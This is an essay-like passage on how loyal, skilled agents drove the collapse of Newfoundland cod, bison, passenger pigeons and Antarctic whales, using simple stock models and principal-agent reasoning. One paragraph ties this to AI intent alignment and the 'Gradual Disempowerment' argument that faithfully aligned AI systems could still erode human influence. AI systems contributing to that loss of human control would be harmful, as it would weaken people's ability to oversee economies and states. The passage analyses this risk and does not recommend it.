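# Fisheries Collapse and Commons Depletion Carried Out by Faithful Agents

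## The question and the terms it needs

A fishery collapses when fish become so scarce that catching them is no longer profitable or a government has to stop it. Economists treat this as one case of the depletion of common-pool resources, which are hard to fence off and from which each user's take leaves less for the others. Herds of bison, flocks of passenger pigeons, whales and many populations of fish have been depleted in this way since the nineteenth century. In many of these cases the people doing the killing worked for somebody else: crews worked for owners, managers for companies, and officials for governments. Did their loyalty and skill speed up the losses or slow them down?

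### Bay Bulls, 1 July 1992

On 1 July 1992 John Crosbie, Canada's fisheries minister, visited Bay Bulls, a harbour about thirty kilometres south of St. John's in Newfoundland. The next day he would close the northern cod fishery, which had supported that coast for about five hundred years and had collapsed. Fishers, plant workers and their families were waiting for him. The Independent's *The Moment that Joined John Crosbie, the Cod, and Us* recounts that one man calmly asked whether he was a Newfoundlander or whether Ottawa was more important. Another man raised his voice, and so did Crosbie, who said, "I didn't take the fish from the goddamn water." Somebody asked who had, and a man shouted, "You and your goddamn people took it." The closure put nearly 30,000 people in the province out of work, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Cod Moratorium of 1992*.

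Everyone there could say that they had done their job. Gene Maloney, a Bay Bulls fisherman, had been out setting cod traps with his crew of three that morning and heard about the closure from his wife when he came in to eat. In Thornhill Verma's *The day the cod collapsed* (2019), he says of his fifty years on the water, "I had to go; that was my living." Crosbie had tried to keep fish plants open. The government's scientists also had a defence. An independent panel on their work, chaired by the university president Leslie Harris, criticised their overconfidence in *Independent Review of the State of the Northern Cod Stock* (Harris, 1990) but accepted that they "had to do the best they could" with short runs of data.

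Fishermen have disagreed about where the blame lies. *Northern Cod*, a report by the House of Commons Standing Committee on Fisheries and Oceans, records that some told the committee in 2005 that greedy companies and bad science had destroyed the cod. But Todd Chafe, who fishes from Petty Harbour, said in the BBC's *Can cod comeback keep a Canadian fishery afloat* (2017) that everybody fished for cod, "so everybody had a hand in destroying it." Some of the work was also dishonest. The committee's report repeats an earlier task force's finding that crews under-reported catches and dumped young fish.

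### Principals, agents and capability

An agent acts on behalf of a principal, which is a person or body such as a shipowner, a ministry or a voter. In a modern fishery these relations form a chain. The crew works for the skipper, and the skipper works for an owner or a company manager, who answers to shareholders. On land, officials and government scientists serve a minister, and the minister serves voters. Some of those voters crew the boats or gut and freeze the fish, so they are both principals and agents.

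A faithful agent does what the principal wants, as the principal understands it, without pursuing private aims that conflict with it. Because the principal's own understanding sets the standard, a faithful skipper fills the hold if the owner wants that this season, even if the same owner will badly want there to be fish in ten years.

Many agents also have more than one principal, so calling an agent faithful says little unless we name the principal. Harris's panel read Canada's constitution as making the minister responsible for the welfare of the stocks, while voters wanted work. *Cod don't vote* (Brubaker 1998), an essay that argues for private ownership of fisheries, quotes Crosbie on the 1990 quota, which the cabinet settled before he took over the fisheries department. He had hoped that a slightly larger quota would save the plant at Trepassey, in his own constituency. This was faithful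 service to Trepassey, but perhaps not to the Canadian public, which also owned the cod. Similarly, the crews who dumped small fish served the boat's earnings but misled the regulator.

Capability means how well an agent achieves the task it has taken on. For fisheries it helps to split it into three:

- catching, which covers finding fish and getting them aboard;
- knowing, which means assessing how many fish there are;
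- bargaining, which means reaching agreements with others and keeping them.

These need not improve together. Harris complained that scientific understanding had lagged behind "our technological capacities to seek, to find and to kill." Bargaining also lagged. In 1986 the international fisheries body for the north-west Atlantic proposed that European Community countries take about 36,000 tonnes of northern cod from the waters just outside Canada's limit, but those countries reported landing about 100,000.

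### Two counterfactual questions

Would the fish have survived if the agents had been more loyal? What if the agents had been more capable? People tend to confuse these two questions when they say that somebody should have done better, but a lack of loyalty and a lack of capability need quite different remedies.

Scientists advised a quota of 125,000 tonnes for 1989, and the government set 235,000. Harris later said, in a remark that Brubaker quotes, that a cut on the advised scale "probably would have saved the day". Oceans North's *Will Northern Cod's Past Also Be Its Future* (2019) points out that hardly anyone has analysed what such a cut would have done, so his opinion is informed but untested. If he was right, whether ministers lacked loyalty depends on whom they owed their first duty to. They lacked it if they owed that duty to the stock, but if they owed it to the people facing layoffs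 that winter, they were loyal and lacked the ability to get those people to accept a smaller quota. The scientists had also believed for years that the stock was much larger than it was, and greater devotion to duty would not have corrected that error.

The answer matters to artificial intelligence (AI) researchers because much of their safety work aims at intent alignment, which means that an AI system tries to do what its user or operator wants. Such a system is a faithful agent in the sense just given. Even if every AI system serves its own user faithfully, the users may still lose something they share, as owners with excellent skippers can lose the fish. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to stop people from gradually losing influence over economies, cultures and states.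 That argument depends on machines replacing human labour, which has no close counterpart at sea, so a fishery is only a partial parallel.

### How a stock grows

A stock is a population of one species that people fish and manage as a unit. FAO's *The Effect of Fishing on Fish*, part of a United Nations manual for fisheries biologists, gives them two questions to answer: how much fish there is, and how much boats can take each year without damaging the stock's ability to keep yielding that amount.

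A very simple model is enough to show how the two are connected. Let B be the biomass, the total weight of fish in the stock. Each year young fish join, the survivors put on weight, and some fish die of natural causes. When the stock is small there are few parents, so it adds little weight in a year. When the sea is crowded, food runs short and deaths roughly cancel growth. The logistic equation captures both effects:

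growth = rB(1 − B/K)

K is the largest stock the waters can support. r is the yearly rate at which the stock grows when it is too small for crowding to matter.

An imaginary stock has K = 1,000,000 tonnes and r = 0.4. At 100,000 tonnes it grows by 0.4 × 100,000 × 0.9, or 36,000 tonnes a year. At 900,000 tonnes it also grows by 36,000, because crowding now limits growth as scarcity did before. At 1,000,000 tonnes it does not grow at all. Growth peaks when the biomass B is K/2, where the slope of the growth curve, r(1 − 2B/K), equals zero. Growth at that point is rK/4, which for this stock is 100,000 tonnes a year at a biomass of 500,000 tonnes.

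Boats can take that 100,000 tonnes every year and leave the stock the same size. Biologists call this catch the maximum sustainable yield (MSY), and they call the stock size that produces it BMSY. Tsikliras and Froese (2019) credit Milner Schaefer with formally introducing the idea in a 1954 model built on this curve.

The model treats the stock as one undivided weight of fish, with no old or young, and assumes that r and K never change, so it can greatly overestimate how fast a stock recovers. If fishing stopped with the example stock at one per cent of K, the stock would return to 500,000 tonnes in about eleven and a half years under the equation. Northern cod had fallen to roughly one per cent of its estimated peak by 1992, and Canada reopened the commercial fishery only in 2024, with a limit of 18,000 tonnes, as Sustainable Fisheries UW's *Northern cod quota controversy* reports. Some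 fishing continued in between, and cod may well grow more slowly than the example stock, but the difference is still too large for the logistic curve to be a reliable guide to when a stock will recover.

### Boats, catch and fishing mortality

The second equation describes the fleet:

catch = qEB

Fishing effort, E, here means the number of boats. Catchability, q, is the share of the stock that one boat removes in a year. Fishing mortality, F, is the rate at which fishing removes fish from the stock, and it equals q times E. If q is 0.001, two hundred boats produce an F of 0.2.

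If the number of boats stays the same for long enough, the stock settles at the size where growth equals catch. Setting rB(1 − B/K) equal to qEB and solving for B gives B = K(1 − qE/r). The results for the example stock are as follows:

| Boats | F | Stock once settled (tonnes) | Yearly catch (tonnes) | Catch per boat (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 750,000 | 75,000 | 750 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 500 |
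| 300 | 0.3 | 250,000 | 75,000 | 250 |
| 400 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A fleet of 300 boats lands no more fish than a fleet of 100, and the stock it fishes is one third the size. At 400 boats, the fishing mortality rate F reaches the stock's intrinsic growth rate r, and the stock declines to zero.

Biologists usually quote F as a continuous rate, like compound interest, so an F of 0.45 removes about 36 per cent of the fish over a year if nothing else adds to the stock or kills them. Harris's panel put the rate for northern cod at 0.45 or higher and wanted it cut to 0.20.

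The last column of the table is the catch rate, the catch per unit of effort. It equals qB in the equation, so as long as q stays fixed, the catch rate rises and falls with the stock, and a biologist can use it as an easy indicator of how many fish there are. If better equipment doubles q while the stock halves, the catch rate stays the same. Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *Cod Moratorium* describes something close to this off Newfoundland, where commercial catch rates stayed high as the cod declined.

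Regulators mostly use a total allowable catch (TAC), a limit on what all boats together may take from a stock in a year or season. A TAC based on a wrong estimate of the stock can allow too much fishing. If the example stock is 500,000 tonnes but the regulator believes it is 1,000,000, a policy of allowing a 20 per cent catch gives a TAC of 200,000 tonnes. That is 40 per cent of the real stock and twice what it can replace, even though every official involved has followed the policy exactly.

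### Open access and the faithful skipper

Open access means that anyone may harvest and no one limits the total. The Grand Banks off Newfoundland came close to this in the 1960s, when there were no catch quotas and foreign fleets could fish almost up to the coast. Open access cannot fully explain why northern cod collapsed, because Canada controlled most of the stock's range from 1977 and set a total allowable catch (TAC) for it every year until the collapse.

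Brubaker describes the incentive that open access creates. A fish that one boat leaves in the water will probably end up in a competitor's net, so even an honourable fisherman takes as much as he can. The example stock shows how strong the incentive is. Let 300 boats be fishing, each landing 250 tonnes. One skipper, worried about the stock, cuts his fishing by a third. Once the stock has adjusted, his catch has dropped by about 83 tonnes a year. The other 299 boats each gain a little over 0.8 tonnes, close to 250 tonnes between them. The fleet as a whole is better off and his owner is worse off, and an owner who wanted the largest catch could fairly accuse him of disloyalty. (Fuel and wages, which the sum ignores, would soften his loss somewhat.)

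Greater skill at catching fish makes depletion worse. If one skipper doubles his q, his catch rises from 250 tonnes to 495 and each of the others loses 2.5 tonnes. If all 300 do it, F rises to 0.6 and the stock collapses.

If all 300 owners bargained and agreed to cut their fishing by a third, the stock would recover to 500,000 tonnes and each boat would land 333 tonnes instead of 250. But if one boat went back to full-time fishing while the rest kept to the agreement, it would land 499 tonnes. A skipper whose owner cared only about that boat's catch would serve the owner faithfully by doing this.

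## Market hunters, railways and the loss of bison and passenger pigeons, 1800s to 1914

In May 1871 George "Hodoo" Brown was hunting bison for meat in western Kansas, but warm weather was spoiling the meat on its way to market. Other hunters at Fort Wallace suggested that he leave the meat and take the hides. Brown did not see what use the hides would be until one of the hunters told him that W. C. Lobenstine, a dealer in Leavenworth, would buy them and send a cheque. Brown skinned bison for their hides on his next trip.

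Another meat hunter, J. Wright Mooar, heard from the same dealer that an English firm wanted 500 hides to try making into leather, and would take any number if the trial worked. In *Buffalo Hunt*, Taylor (2011) pieced this story together from diaries and newspapers. He writes that in late 1870 or early 1871, tanners in England and Germany found a cheap way to turn bison hides into leather. Until then, traders had bought mostly robes, the thick-haired skins of bison killed in midwinter. The new leather was tough enough for shoe soles and for the belts that drove factory machines, so hunters could now sell the hides of bison shot anywhere and at any time of year.

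Merchants in the Kansas railway towns organised the supply of bison hides. William Hornaday, the Smithsonian Institution's chief taxidermist, described their business in *The Extermination of the American Bison* (1889), relying heavily on Colonel Richard Dodge, an army officer who had watched it. A typical party had one shooter, two skinners and a cook. The merchant supplied food and ammunition and paid each man a share of what the hides fetched. By custom, a party had a right to the ground it reached first, but no custom or law limited how many animals it killed there.

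### The speed of the slaughter

Taylor puts the bison population at 25 to 30 million in the sixteenth century and 10 to 15 million in about 1865. By the late 1880s fewer than 100 wild bison remained in the Great Plains states. Assuming logistic growth, room for 15 million bison and a growth rate r of 0.2, he calculates a largest sustainable kill of 750,000 a year. Dodge estimated that white hunters killed about 1.5 million bison from the southern herd alone in each of 1872 and 1873.

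Dodge's figures are rough. Only one of the three main railways told him how many hides it had carried, so he tripled its numbers. He then allowed for bison that hunters shot but got no saleable hide from: he counted three dead bison for each hide sent to market in 1872, two in 1873 and one and a quarter in 1874. The ratio fell as the crews learned to shoot, skin and cure properly. If his ratios are right, the crews' improving skill did not spare any bison at first, because in 1873 they sent 50% more hides to market and killed about as many animals as the year before.

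Better rifles also helped the hunters. Hornaday wrote that it took fifteen to twenty-five hunters on horseback to kill a thousand bison in a season. One man lying hidden with a long-range breech-loading rifle often killed one to three thousand, because the animals tended to stand still while their neighbours fell. Vic Smith, a Montana hunter, shot 107 in about an hour without moving.

Taylor shows that hunting of the southern herd went on in Texas until 1879, although Hornaday thought the herd was gone by 1875. Taylor also shows that railways carried about 200,000 bison hides to New York in 1875–76. In the north, the Sioux kept most hide hunters away until the US Army defeated them in the late 1870s. By 1882 some 5,000 white hunters and skinners were working the northern range. A fur buyer estimated for Hornaday that Dakota and Montana shipped 50,000 hides and robes in 1881, 200,000 in 1882,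 40,000 in 1883 and one carload in 1884.

The hunters had no better idea of the herd's size than anyone else. In the autumn of 1883 nearly all of them bought supplies as usual, often for hundreds of dollars, but they found almost nothing to shoot, and most went bankrupt.

Railways made this trade much easier, and Hornaday thought that without them the bison would have lasted perhaps twenty years longer. Taylor gives them a smaller role because the Union Pacific reached Cheyenne in 1867 and the Kansas Pacific reached Denver in 1870, before the hide boom began.

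### Why the price did not rise

When hunters flood a market, the price normally falls and some of them quit. When the animal becomes scarce, the price normally rises, which may tempt hunters to pursue the last ones but also lets owners and legislators see that something valuable is running out. Taylor argues that neither happened with bison hides, because cattle hides could replace them in most uses, and a tanner who could not get bison bought cattle hides from Buenos Aires. Even in 1875, the peak year, bison made up only 3 or 4 per cent of the hides traded between countries. Taylor estimates that the American hide price was $3.93 in 1871, $3.84 in 1875 and $3.40 in 1881.

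Nobody recorded how many bison hides left the country, so he estimated that too. He took the value of all hide exports from American trade statistics and divided it by the price to get the number of hides. To subtract the cattle hides, he used a model of the national herd to estimate how many cattle were slaughtered each year. He assumed that exporters shipped 1 per cent of those hides in 1870, before the bison trade began, and that the share rose steadily to 1.7 per cent in 1886, after that trade had ended. The remainder came to almost six million bison hides, about five million of them from the southern herd. Allowing for waste, he estimates that hunters killed almost nine million bison to supply these exports.

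As a check, Taylor looked at the importing countries. During the southern slaughter, the American share of raw hides entering Britain and France rose by nearly five percentage points, from almost nothing. There was no similar rise in Canada, which had no known industry tanning bison hides. During the northern slaughter, Taylor found only a small rise that could be due to chance, so the evidence for an export boom is much stronger in the south.

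The flat price is less certain than the exports. Hardly any bison prices survive, so Taylor built his price series for hides in general, using an index of leather prices. He did find 36 months of prices for bison sole leather, from 1878 to 1880, and they moved closely with those of other leathers. But prices on the plains were lower and less stable. Hornaday reports 50 cents to $1.25 a hide, with a sudden drop at Wichita to 25 or 50 cents. Hunting still paid, because a good crew could take 1,500 hides a month. At a dollar each, those hides brought in $1,500 before the cost of wagons and cartridges, compared with the $200 or so that four men could earn in other work.

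Scarcity raised the price of bison trophies. In 1887, when about 200 bison were left in the south-west, two parties killed 52 of them and sold the heads and skins for mounting, at up to $150 for an adult bull. *Rarity Value and Species Extinction* describes how this can drive a species to extinction. Hunting usually becomes unprofitable before the last animals die, because they are so hard to find, but if buyers prize rarity, the price can rise fast enough to keep hunting profitable.

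### The Army and the bill of 1874

Many historians have blamed the loss of the bison on the US government, which was at war with the peoples who lived on them. Columbus Delano, President Grant's secretary of the interior, wrote in 1873 that he "would not seriously regret the total disappearance of the buffalo", because it would make Native Americans depend on farming. He also refused to keep hide hunters out of Sioux lands. Generals Sherman and Sheridan said similar things. The historian David Smits argued in 1994 that the Army had a policy of exterminating the bison and passed it down in secret orders. He collected many accounts of soldiers killing bison wastefully.

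Taylor replies that nobody has found such an order, and that the accounts describe soldiers killing tens or hundreds of bison at a time, whereas the hide trade took millions. The timing also supports his view. American hide exports to England averaged $50,000 a year from 1866 to 1870 and passed $2 million in 1873, and a new tanning method explains that jump better than hostility that already existed. But the Army did open the northern range by defeating the Sioux, and Taylor accepts that the evidence of government complicity is much stronger than the evidence of a plan.

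The clearest test of the government's wishes was an 1874 bill whose history Hornaday traces. It would have barred anyone except Native Americans from killing female bison in the federal territories, or from killing more males than they could use or sell, with a fine of $100 for each animal. In the House debate, one member endorsed Delano's view that the herds should disappear. Supporters read out a letter from an Army general, W. B. Hazen, who argued that the government would surely protect a million oxen if it owned them. Both chambers passed the bill, but it lapsed because Grant had not signed it when the session ended.

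Taylor calls the bill's failure a pocket veto, meaning that Grant blocked it by not signing it. Its sponsor, Greenbury Fort, told the House in 1876 that he understood it had failed "merely for want of time". The House passed it again that year by 104 votes to 36, but it never got out of a Senate committee. Even if Grant had signed it, the bill would have done little for the southern herd, because it covered only territories, and Kansas and Texas were states. It might have helped the northern herd in Dakota and Montana if anyone had enforced it.

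Canada's smaller bison herd was gone by 1879, although there had been no hide boom there. Métis and First Nations hunters had killed the animals for their own food, for robes, and for the dried meat that the Hudson's Bay Company bought to feed its boat crews. Demand from European tanners therefore explains the speed of the American slaughter, but slower trades could also wipe out a herd.

### Netters on the telegraph line

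The passenger pigeon was probably the most abundant bird in North America, with three to five billion alive in the nineteenth century. It ate acorns, beechnuts and other tree nuts, which are plentiful in different places from year to year, so its nesting colonies moved each spring. A colony could spread across much of a state, as one did in Wisconsin in 1871, and then not return for years. This movement protected the birds from people who hunted only near home.

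The telegraph and the railway removed this protection. News of a nesting spread by telegraph, professional netters arrived by train, and trains carried the birds to the cities, either killed for food or alive for shooting contests. In the fishery equation, catchability stayed high as the flocks shrank, because the netters no longer had to search for them.

Stanton (2014), in *Present-day risk assessment would have predicted the extinction of the passenger pigeon*, tested whether this trade was enough to destroy the species. She built 6,000 versions of a population model, with different combinations of netting, forest clearance and disturbed colonies, and ran each 1,000 times. In the results, commercial hunting was the main cause and loss of forest contributed. Many of the inputs were guesses based on related birds. The heaviest netting in the model took ten million pigeons a year, a third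 of one per cent of a population of three billion. If the population was that large, netting probably did much of its harm by breaking up colonies, or after the numbers had already fallen.

Geneticists have disagreed about whether passenger pigeon numbers were falling anyway. Hung, Shaner and colleagues (2014), in *Drastic population fluctuations explain the rapid extinction of the passenger pigeon*, found very little variety in DNA from preserved birds. They inferred a breeding population about one ten-thousandth of what eyewitnesses reported, according to Science News' *Passenger pigeon population had booms and busts*. They concluded that the species had gone through enormous booms and crashes. On their account, hunters may have struck during a natural decline.

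Murray, Soares and colleagues (2017), in *Natural selection shaped the rise and fall of passenger pigeon genomic diversity*, compared 41 mitochondrial and four nuclear genomes and explained the low genetic diversity differently. Natural selection is very efficient in a huge population. Helpful mutations spread quickly along with the DNA next to them, harmful mutations disappear along with the DNA next to them, and both processes reduce diversity. The method that Hung's team used could therefore make a stable population of billions look small. This removes much of the genetic evidence for population crashes, though a bird that lived on such an unreliable food may still have had bad decades. Neither team ruled out hunting as a cause of the extinction. *The ecological significance of extremely large flocks of birds* (2019) draws on both studies and adds no new pigeon DNA.

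### Too few to breed

A species that depends on crowds can die out even after the hunters have given up. A large colony has more eggs and chicks than the local hawks and foxes can eat, and many birds searching together find food sooner. When numbers fall too low, these advantages disappear and each pair raises fewer young, which biologists call an Allee effect. The ecologist Enrique Bucher argued in 1992 that lost forest mattered more than hunting, because hunting for profit should have eased off as colonies became rare, but an Allee effect could have continued the decline after that.

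Taylor gives a common way to add it to the logistic curve, in a footnote about bison:

growth = rB(B/A − 1)(1 − B/K)

Here B is the number of animals and A is the smallest population that can sustain itself. If K is 1,000,000 birds, A is 100,000 and r is 0.1, a population of 200,000 grows by 16,000 in a year, while one of 50,000 shrinks by about 2,400 even without hunting and keeps shrinking until it is extinct.

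Nobody knows the value of A for the passenger pigeon, or how sharp the threshold was. Stanton found no data from which to model the effect and treated a fall below 1,000 females as extinction. She notes that observers often saw small colonies and even single pairs nesting alone, so the bird did not breed only in vast crowds. It is unknown whether those nests raised enough young to sustain the species.

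### Orders and owners

People in the hide trade did what their customers asked. Tanners ordered hides from dealers, dealers bought them from hunters, and merchants funded the hunters in return for a share of the proceeds. If one hunter had spared a herd, the next camp would probably have killed it, just as competitors catch the fish that a careful skipper leaves. White hunters could not legally enter Indian Territory, so they lined the southern border of Kansas and killed the bison as the herds came out.

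More loyalty to any of these principals would only have produced more hides. None of them had authority over the whole herd. Congress came closest, because much of the range was federal land, and in 1874 it voted for limits. But the officials who would have had to enforce them answered to Delano, who welcomed the bison's disappearance. No one had even that much authority over the pigeons, since a colony might nest in a different state each spring, outside the jurisdiction of the legislature that had tried to protect it.

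Hornaday blamed greed, good rifles, the hunters' preference for cows and the animals' own "phenomenal stupidity", but he blamed the government most. He argued that the killing grounds were well known and nobody could sell hides by the thousand in secret, so a tax of 50 cents a robe would have paid for enough wardens. Taylor doubts that wardens could have policed so much empty country and suggests a tax at the ports instead. He adds that the federal government already limited the fur seal harvest on Alaska's Pribilof Islands to 100,000 animals a year. Hornaday is less reliable on Native American hunters, whom he treated with contempt and blamed equally for the loss of the northern herd. He had also shot some of the last wild bison, in Montana in 1886, for the Smithsonian's display.

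Meanwhile, some ranchers had caught calves and begun to breed them. Unlike wild bison, these animals had owners who could forbid shooting them. Hornaday counted 256 pure-bred bison in captivity at the start of 1889, and about 200 more under government protection in Yellowstone National Park. Most bison alive today descend from a few such herds. Captive passenger pigeons often tried to breed but rarely raised young, and the last one, Martha, died at the Cincinnati Zoo in 1914.

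## Industrial whaling and the Soviet plan, 1904 to 1979

In 1904 a Norwegian captain named Larsen took a whaling vessel into the Southern Ocean and found blue, fin, humpback and sperm whales in enormous numbers. Other companies soon followed. Clapham and Ivashchenko, in *A Whale of a Deception* (2009), estimate that the industry killed almost 900,000 whales in the Southern Hemisphere over the next four decades.

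New equipment had allowed whalers to hunt the largest whales. Steam-powered catcher boats could overtake blue and fin whales, which had been too fast for boats with sails or oars. Crews killed the whales from a distance with explosive harpoons and pumped compressed air into the carcasses to keep them afloat. From the 1920s, crews on factory ships hauled whales aboard and cut them up at sea, so a fleet could hunt for months without a shore station.

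The men who used this equipment worked for companies or, in the Soviet Union, for a ministry. Unlike the bison hunters, they eventually had an international regulator, which set limits for the whole Antarctic.

### Pay by the share and by the whale

American whaling owners in the nineteenth century usually paid each man a "lay", a fixed fraction of what the voyage earned, instead of wages. A captain's lay was often near one fifteenth, and a novice's could be one two-hundredth or less. A voyage could last three or four years, and an owner in New Bedford had no way to watch the crew, but paying by the share gave everyone aboard the same reason he had to fill the hold.

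The gunner, who fired the harpoon, was the key man on a twentieth-century catcher boat. Companies commonly paid gunners a wage plus a bonus for each whale, which gave them a reason to shoot the first whale they saw, even a young one with little oil. The whaling convention signed in Geneva in 1931 tried to correct this. Article 7 required any pay based on results to depend largely on the size, species, value and oil yield of the whales, "and not merely upon the number of whales taken." The rules attached to a 1946 treaty repeated the clause and banned bonuses for killing lactating females.

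These clauses changed what an owner paid his gunner for, on the assumption that the gunner would serve him. A gunner who earned more for a large whale might leave the small ones alone, but he also had a stronger reason to chase blue whales, which were the largest and were already becoming scarce.

Paying by size also seems to have backfired on some Japanese fleets after the Second World War. In *Too Much Is Never Enough* (2014), Ivashchenko and Clapham repeat a Japanese account in which each catcher had its own quota and earned a bigger bonus for a big whale, so the crew killed several whales in a day and delivered only the largest. The rest were left out of the statistics. One estimate puts the unreported whales at several hundred per fleet, though Ivashchenko and Clapham got the account second-hand.

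### The blue whale unit

In December 1946 fifteen countries signed the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling in Washington. The convention's stated purpose was to conserve whale stocks and so make possible the "orderly development of the whaling industry." It created the International Whaling Commission, which met every year from 1949. Each member country sent a commissioner.

The commission set a limit on the total Antarctic catch in blue whale units. One unit was one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales, because these numbers of whales gave about the same amount of oil. The unit dated from 1931, when it was meant to limit the supply of oil to the market. A limit of 15,000 units allowed 15,000 blue whales, 30,000 fin whales, 90,000 sei whales or any equivalent mixture.

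This pooled limit was hardest on the largest species. A gunner who saw a blue whale and a fin whale together would chase the blue, since it yielded twice the oil. Blue whales were still hunted after they became rare, because fin whales paid for the voyage and the catchers shot any blue whale they met. The bison hide hunters, by contrast, went bankrupt and stopped when the bison ran out.

The fishery equations show how this can drive a species extinct. In an invented example, a fleet imposes a fishing mortality F of 0.06 on two species, one with a growth rate r of 0.10 and the other with an r of 0.05. The first species' population settles at 40 per cent of its natural size and continues to support the fleet. The second loses whales faster than it can replace them and dies out.

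Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, in *Soviet catches of whales in the North Pacific* (2013), note that blue whales were never the main target of Soviet fleets in the region, which searched mainly for sperm whales. But crews prized blue whales when they found them, and the fleets killed 1,621.

Separate catch limits for each species would have let the commission stop the hunt for one while allowing it for another. Members began discussing such limits in 1956, but Norway and the Netherlands vigorously opposed them. The commission banned the killing of some species outright, including humpbacks throughout the Southern Hemisphere in 1963, but it did not agree to separate limits until 1971 for the North Pacific and 1972 for the Antarctic. By then, according to Sidney Holt, a British fisheries scientist who advised the commission, there were "hardly any 'BWUs' [blue whale units] left in the ocean."

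### The commissioners and the scientists

The convention forbade the commission to divide the catch among countries, so that the established whaling nations could not keep newcomers out. Every fleet therefore raced to kill as much of the total as it could before the season closed, a contest members called the Whaling Olympics.

Commissioners mostly defended their own fleets. Companies had invested heavily in ships, and because whales breed slowly, an owner could even profit from wiping them out and investing the money elsewhere. The Dutch were the most stubborn. Their scientists, notably E. J. Slijper, rejected any assessment that showed a decline, and could always point to uncertainty in the counts. In 1957 the commission recorded a "unanimous view" that fin whales were seriously depleted, although the Netherlands disagreed. A year later the Dutch commissioner proposed raising the limit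 to 16,000 units.

Members could also exempt themselves from a decision by objecting to it within 90 days. The drafters had included this right to keep all the whaling countries in the convention. Seven members used it in the mid-1950s against a cut to 14,500 units, and Norway still hunts whales under its objection to the 1982 moratorium on commercial whaling.

From 1958 the five countries that hunted in the Antarctic negotiated national shares outside the commission. The Soviet Union quickly accepted 20 per cent, but the others took more than three years to divide the rest. For part of that time, Norway and the Netherlands withdrew from the convention and countries set their own limits. At one point the talks stalled over whether the Netherlands should get a bonus of 80 units or 90. Its final share was 6 per cent, or 900 units, though its single fleet had caught 615 units the season before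 and caught 457 the season after.

The historians Tønnessen and Johnsen, quoted by Ivashchenko and Clapham, concluded that the Dutch wanted to prevent any agreement so that their company could keep hunting without restriction. If so, the Dutch delegates served it faithfully and well. More skilful negotiators with the same instructions would probably have won larger shares for their countries without lowering the total.

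In the early 1960s the commission asked three outside experts, Holt, Douglas Chapman and Kay Radway Allen, to assess the Antarctic stocks. This Committee of Three produced the commission's first formal stock assessments. The figures below, from Ivashchenko and Clapham, show the limits before and after the committee reported.

| Antarctic season | Limit (blue whale units) | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
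| 1954–55 | 15,500 | Scientists had advised 14,500 |
| 1955–56 | 15,000 | Seven countries then objected to 14,500 |
| 1959–60 | No common limit | Fleets caught 15,512 |
| 1962–63 | 15,000 | Fleets caught about 12,800 |
| 1963–64 | 9,000 | First cut after the committee's advice |
| 1965–66 | 4,500 | |
| 1966–67 | 3,500 | Japan, the Soviet Union and Norway shared it |

The committee's share of the credit is hard to judge. Its assessments gave the commission figures that were much harder to dismiss. But by 1962–63 the fleets could not reach the limit, even counting unreported Soviet catches, so the whales were running out whatever anyone advised. Britain and the Netherlands were also leaving the Antarctic, and Japan was buying fleets from them and from Norway to get their shares of the catch. The number of fleets fell from twenty-one in 1961–62 to fifteen in 1964–65.

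### Targets and bonuses in the Soviet fleets

The Soviet Union began whaling in 1932 with the *Aleut*, a converted American cargo ship. It sent a second factory ship, the *Slava*, to the Antarctic in 1946. Norwegians worked aboard for its first two seasons, and the illegal catches began in the third, 1948–49. Between 1959 and 1963 the country added five more fleets. Two had the largest whaling factory ships ever built, each carrying about 560 people.

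Other countries were scaling back by then. Alfred Berzin, a biologist who ran the whale laboratory in Vladivostok, wrote a memoir of the industry after the Soviet Union fell, *The Truth About Soviet Whaling* (Berzin, 2008). He says the fisheries administration ordered the new ships without consulting its scientists, who already knew how depleted the southern whales were.

Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell reconstructed the system behind illegal Soviet whaling from secret reports and interviews with former whalers and biologists (*Soviet Illegal Whaling*, 2011). The State Planning Committee in Moscow set targets for every industry, and each whaling fleet had five-year, yearly and monthly targets. The most important target was gross output, the total weight of the whales caught. Whales were too big to weigh, so crews measured their length and looked up the weight in a table.

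Workers earned a bonus of 25 per cent of salary if their fleet met its target, and 60 per cent if it beat the target by 20 per cent. The bonus was monthly, so a crew that had done well in January still had to meet the target for February. There was a further bonus for the whole season.

Planners often based the next year's target on what the fleet had just produced. In 1961–62 the *Sovetskaya Rossiya* fleet had a target of 128,500 tonnes and produced about 141,900. Its next target was 138,150 tonnes, and it produced about 154,000. If a fleet beats its target by 10 per cent each year and the result becomes the new target, the target grows by 61 per cent in five years.

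A rising target also gives workers a reason to hold back, because beating it makes next year's target harder. Ivashchenko and colleagues found only one fleet that beat a yearly target by 20 per cent, the *Dalniy Vostok* in 1967, although they had only some of the reports. Crews may have been holding back, but a shortage of whales could explain the rarity of such large catches just as well. In the 1970s men on the *Sovetskaya Ukraina* did limit the catch they reported so that the ministry would not raise their target, but they had already killed the whales they concealed.

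Captains who fell short could lose their rank, and workers with poor ratings lost their places for the next season in one of the country's best-paid industries. Reports identified the people responsible, and one from 1965 attributed a catcher boat's shortfall to the "neglect and passiveness of the crew."

The crews were also very good at finding whales. Sometimes twenty or more catchers spread out in a line, eight to ten nautical miles apart, and kept in touch by radio. When one found whales, others joined it. In November 1966 the *Sovetskaya Ukraina* fleet killed 238 humpbacks in ten days in the Arabian Sea, where it had no right to hunt them.

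### Rotten whales that counted

Fisheries officials judged whaling by gross output, as they did fishing. A trawler's gross output is close to the weight of fish it can sell, but whaling crews threw away much of each animal. A rotten whale counted as much as a fresh one because the target was set in whales caught, not in oil or meat produced.

Catcher boats sometimes hunted 200 nautical miles from the factory ship, and many of the whales they towed back had already gone bad. When catches were heavy, others rotted while waiting to be processed. Workers measured and recorded these carcasses but often kept only the blubber, and they threw some overboard whole.

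According to the *Sovetskaya Rossiya* fleet's figures for 1961–62, it made roughly 27,300 tonnes of blubber products, 5,400 of meat, 5,500 of bone meal and 800 of liver from about 141,900 tonnes of whale, or 27 per cent of the weight. For the *Dalniy Vostok* in 1964 the share was 26 per cent. Drying and boiling remove water, so the crews must have used rather more of the carcass than these percentages suggest.

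The fleets had separate targets for meat, bone meal and other products, but gross output came first. Berzin recalls that the *Aleut* had a canning line, which produced 4,574 boxes in its second season. The fleet removed the line as catches grew.

### Two sets of records

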